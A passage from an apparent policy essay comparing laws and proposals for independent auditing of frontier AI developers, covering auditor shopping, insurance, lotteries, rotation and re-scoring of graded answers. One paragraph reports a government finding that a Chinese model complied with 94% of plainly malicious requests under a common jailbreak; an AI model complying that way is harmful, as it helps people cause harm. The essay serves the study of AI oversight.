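| California SB 813 | No | Developer | The model's risks, by methods the IVO proposes |
| California AB 1405 | No | Company, from a state register | Internal controls |
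| Connecticut's pilot | No, but certification helps in court | Typically the developer, from up to five IVOs | Grounds for certification, which could include a score |
| Virginia's study | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, for the largest developers | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Risk management |
| White House accord | Only by voluntary promise | Each company | Not specified in the list of deadlines |

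Where these measures involve an auditor, the developer can choose the auditor. None of them requires a developer to have an outside body score its model against a limit set by law.

### Who should do the scoring?

Supporters of IVOs argue that private competition will produce better tests than legislation. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposes "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a version he calls "private governance", and the non-profit Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, has turned it into model legislation. As AI Frontiers summarises their case, legislators understand AI less well than the companies that build it and rules fixed in advance go out of date, while private verifiers are closer to the technology and can keep improving their methods.

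This is a good argument for letting private bodies design tests, but a weaker one for letting developers choose which body tests their models, because competition rewards verifiers for pleasing whoever picks them. Hadfield's proposal relies on the government to set the required outcomes and hold verifiers to them, so a verifier that passed dangerous models could lose its licence. But the government can find out that the models are dangerous only by waiting for accidents or by testing some of them itself, which would require a grader of its own.

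In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have far more access than they have now, including to the inside of models, company records and staff. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models. The researchers set out four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels technically out of reach for now.

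Of the private-audit proposals, the one by Brundage and colleagues deals most directly with evaluator shopping. They call for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the scandals of the early 2000s.

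They would let auditors define their own metrics and criteria instead of accepting the company's. That prevents a developer from imposing a lenient rubric, but it also means that two auditors may give the same model different scores. The contract terms would therefore have to work well. Several of the paper's contributors belong to organisations that evaluate AI or might sell audits, and Ball and a Fathom employee are among them too. (A note explains that contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim.)

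The AI Frontiers essay proposes compulsory liability insurance. An IVO that passes a dangerous model may lose some of its reputation, while an insurer that misjudges the same model has to pay the claims. A developer could still look for the most lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money and so would have a reason to choose an accurate grader or charge a higher premium.

That reasoning works better for harms that are frequent and easy to trace, such as bad medical advice, than for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the insurance pays at most $1 billion. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year, but the insurer's is only $1 million. The insurer would gain little by paying for an expensive test of that risk. Insurers may also be reluctant to take part. Brundage and colleagues mention that some have asked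 regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies.

Government testers have no clients to lose, and a developer can't shop among them if its country has only one. Some AI companies now support compulsory testing, though not necessarily by the government. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a June 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a qualified third party should test powerful models for four dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control. That would go further than the Illinois audit, because the tester would examine the model as well as the company's compliance.

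Governments, however, have their own interests. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, had complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The gap is large enough that most reasonable graders would probably agree on the ranking. But the American government was comparing American products with a rival country's, so if the result had been closer, readers would have had reason to want a second opinion. A government tester can also make mistakes that no competitor can expose. The US Environmental Protection Agency was independent of Volkswagen and still approved its diesels.

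### Are there any standards to audit against?

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups object that AI auditing isn't yet a profession. They call the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and say it lacks standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for complex audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which quotes the letter, largely agrees and concludes that the main obstacle to compulsory audits has been the lack of such a framework.

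People with less to gain from delay have made similar criticisms. The Illinois act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to a detailed body of rules, but AI safety has no equivalent. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, write that the statute describes a profession that doesn't exist. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in its guide *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because accountants may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

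This objection counts more against outside scoring than against the compliance audits that Illinois requires. An auditor doesn't need a theory of harm to check whether a company published its framework, used the judge named in it and explained any changes within 30 days. Deciding whether 4% or 12% of a model's answers are harmful is much harder without an agreed rubric.

The shortage of standards also makes auditor shopping easier, because there are few rules for an auditor to break. California's legislature tried to address this with SB 813, which the industry opposed too. BSA, a software trade group, called a state system for independent verification organizations (IVOs) premature and wanted California to build on national and international standards. That would avoid a different set of rules in each state, but developers would keep choosing their own graders until those standards existed.

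### Lotteries, pooled fees, rotation and re-scoring

The most direct remedy for auditor shopping is to assign auditors by lottery. The regulator keeps a list of qualified auditors and draws one for each model, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. In 2010, the US Senate approved a similar plan for a board to assign agencies to rate complex financial products. The final law required a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never introduced the system.

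Expertise is the main difficulty. An auditor that is good at testing chatbots for bad medical advice may know nothing about biological weapons. The regulator could draw auditors separately for each subject, but if only three organisations can do the biological tests and one has a conflict of interest, the draw is between two. Developers may also try to influence who gets onto the list.

With pooled fees, developers pay into a fund that pays the auditors. Anthropic's policy framework suggests pooled or government funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois can divide its administrative costs among the large developers, which gives the state part of what it would need for pooling. But pooling does little if each developer still chooses its auditor and the fund pays for each audit, because an auditor that lost a client would lose the same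 income as before.

Rotation limits how long an auditor can keep a client. In the earlier example, an honest fail costs the auditor $3 million in expected future fees. A limit of three years in a row greatly reduces that:

| Arrangement | Expected fees lost by failing the model |
|---|---|
| No limit on rehiring | $3 million |
| Three-year limit, first audit | $570,000 |
| Three-year limit, second audit | $300,000 |
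| Three-year limit, third audit | Nothing |

The last figure is a little optimistic, because an auditor in its final year may still want a reputation for leniency among other developers. Rotation also discards knowledge. METR relied on Anthropic's researchers to explain the company's internal data, and a new auditor would need the same explanations. Each change of auditor also exposes the developer's secrets to more people.

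In re-scoring, the AI version of a back-check, a second body regrades a random sample of the answers an auditor has graded, much as outside doctors reread scans from a cancer trial. Suppose an auditor misses 30 harmful answers in every 1,000 it grades, and the regulator will tolerate 10. If the regulator regrades 300 answers and investigates when it finds seven or more misses, it would catch this auditor about 80% of the time. It would wrongly investigate an auditor that misses only 10 per 1,000 about 3% of the time.

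The checks needn't be frequent if the penalty is severe. Suppose the auditor has five clients, each worth $9 million in future fees, and would lose its licence if caught. If the regulator rechecked one audit in ten, a false pass would cost the auditor an expected $3.6 million ($0.1 \times 0.8 \times \$45$ million), more than the $3 million it would gain. But the threat is less credible when there are few auditors. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four global accounting firms remained, and regulators have had good reason to avoid losing another.

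| Safeguard | What it removes | Expertise | Access and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | The developer's choice of auditor | May send an auditor who doesn't know the subject | The developer must prepare to admit any auditor on the list |
| Pooled fees | Direct payment by the developer | Little effect | Little effect |
| Rotation | Most of the value of being rehired | Loses what the last auditor learned | More people see the secrets over time |
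| Re-scoring | The auditor's freedom to be lenient unnoticed | Needs a second qualified body, for a small sample | A second body sees the answers |

Re-scoring is probably the best place to start, because it works no matter who chose the auditor and costs little once somebody has stored the answers. It also lets a regulator measure how much auditors differ. If they barely differ, developers have little reason to shop around and the regulator may not need a lottery.

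The Illinois act could make re-scoring difficult. It lets developers forbid auditors to copy, keep or remove materials, or to take notes. The developer has to keep the audit report, but the audit section doesn't mention the model's answers, so there may be nothing left to re-score. California's register has the better rule, because auditors must keep the documents needed to show the basis for their results. For answers about weapons, the second body could run its grader on the developer's computers.
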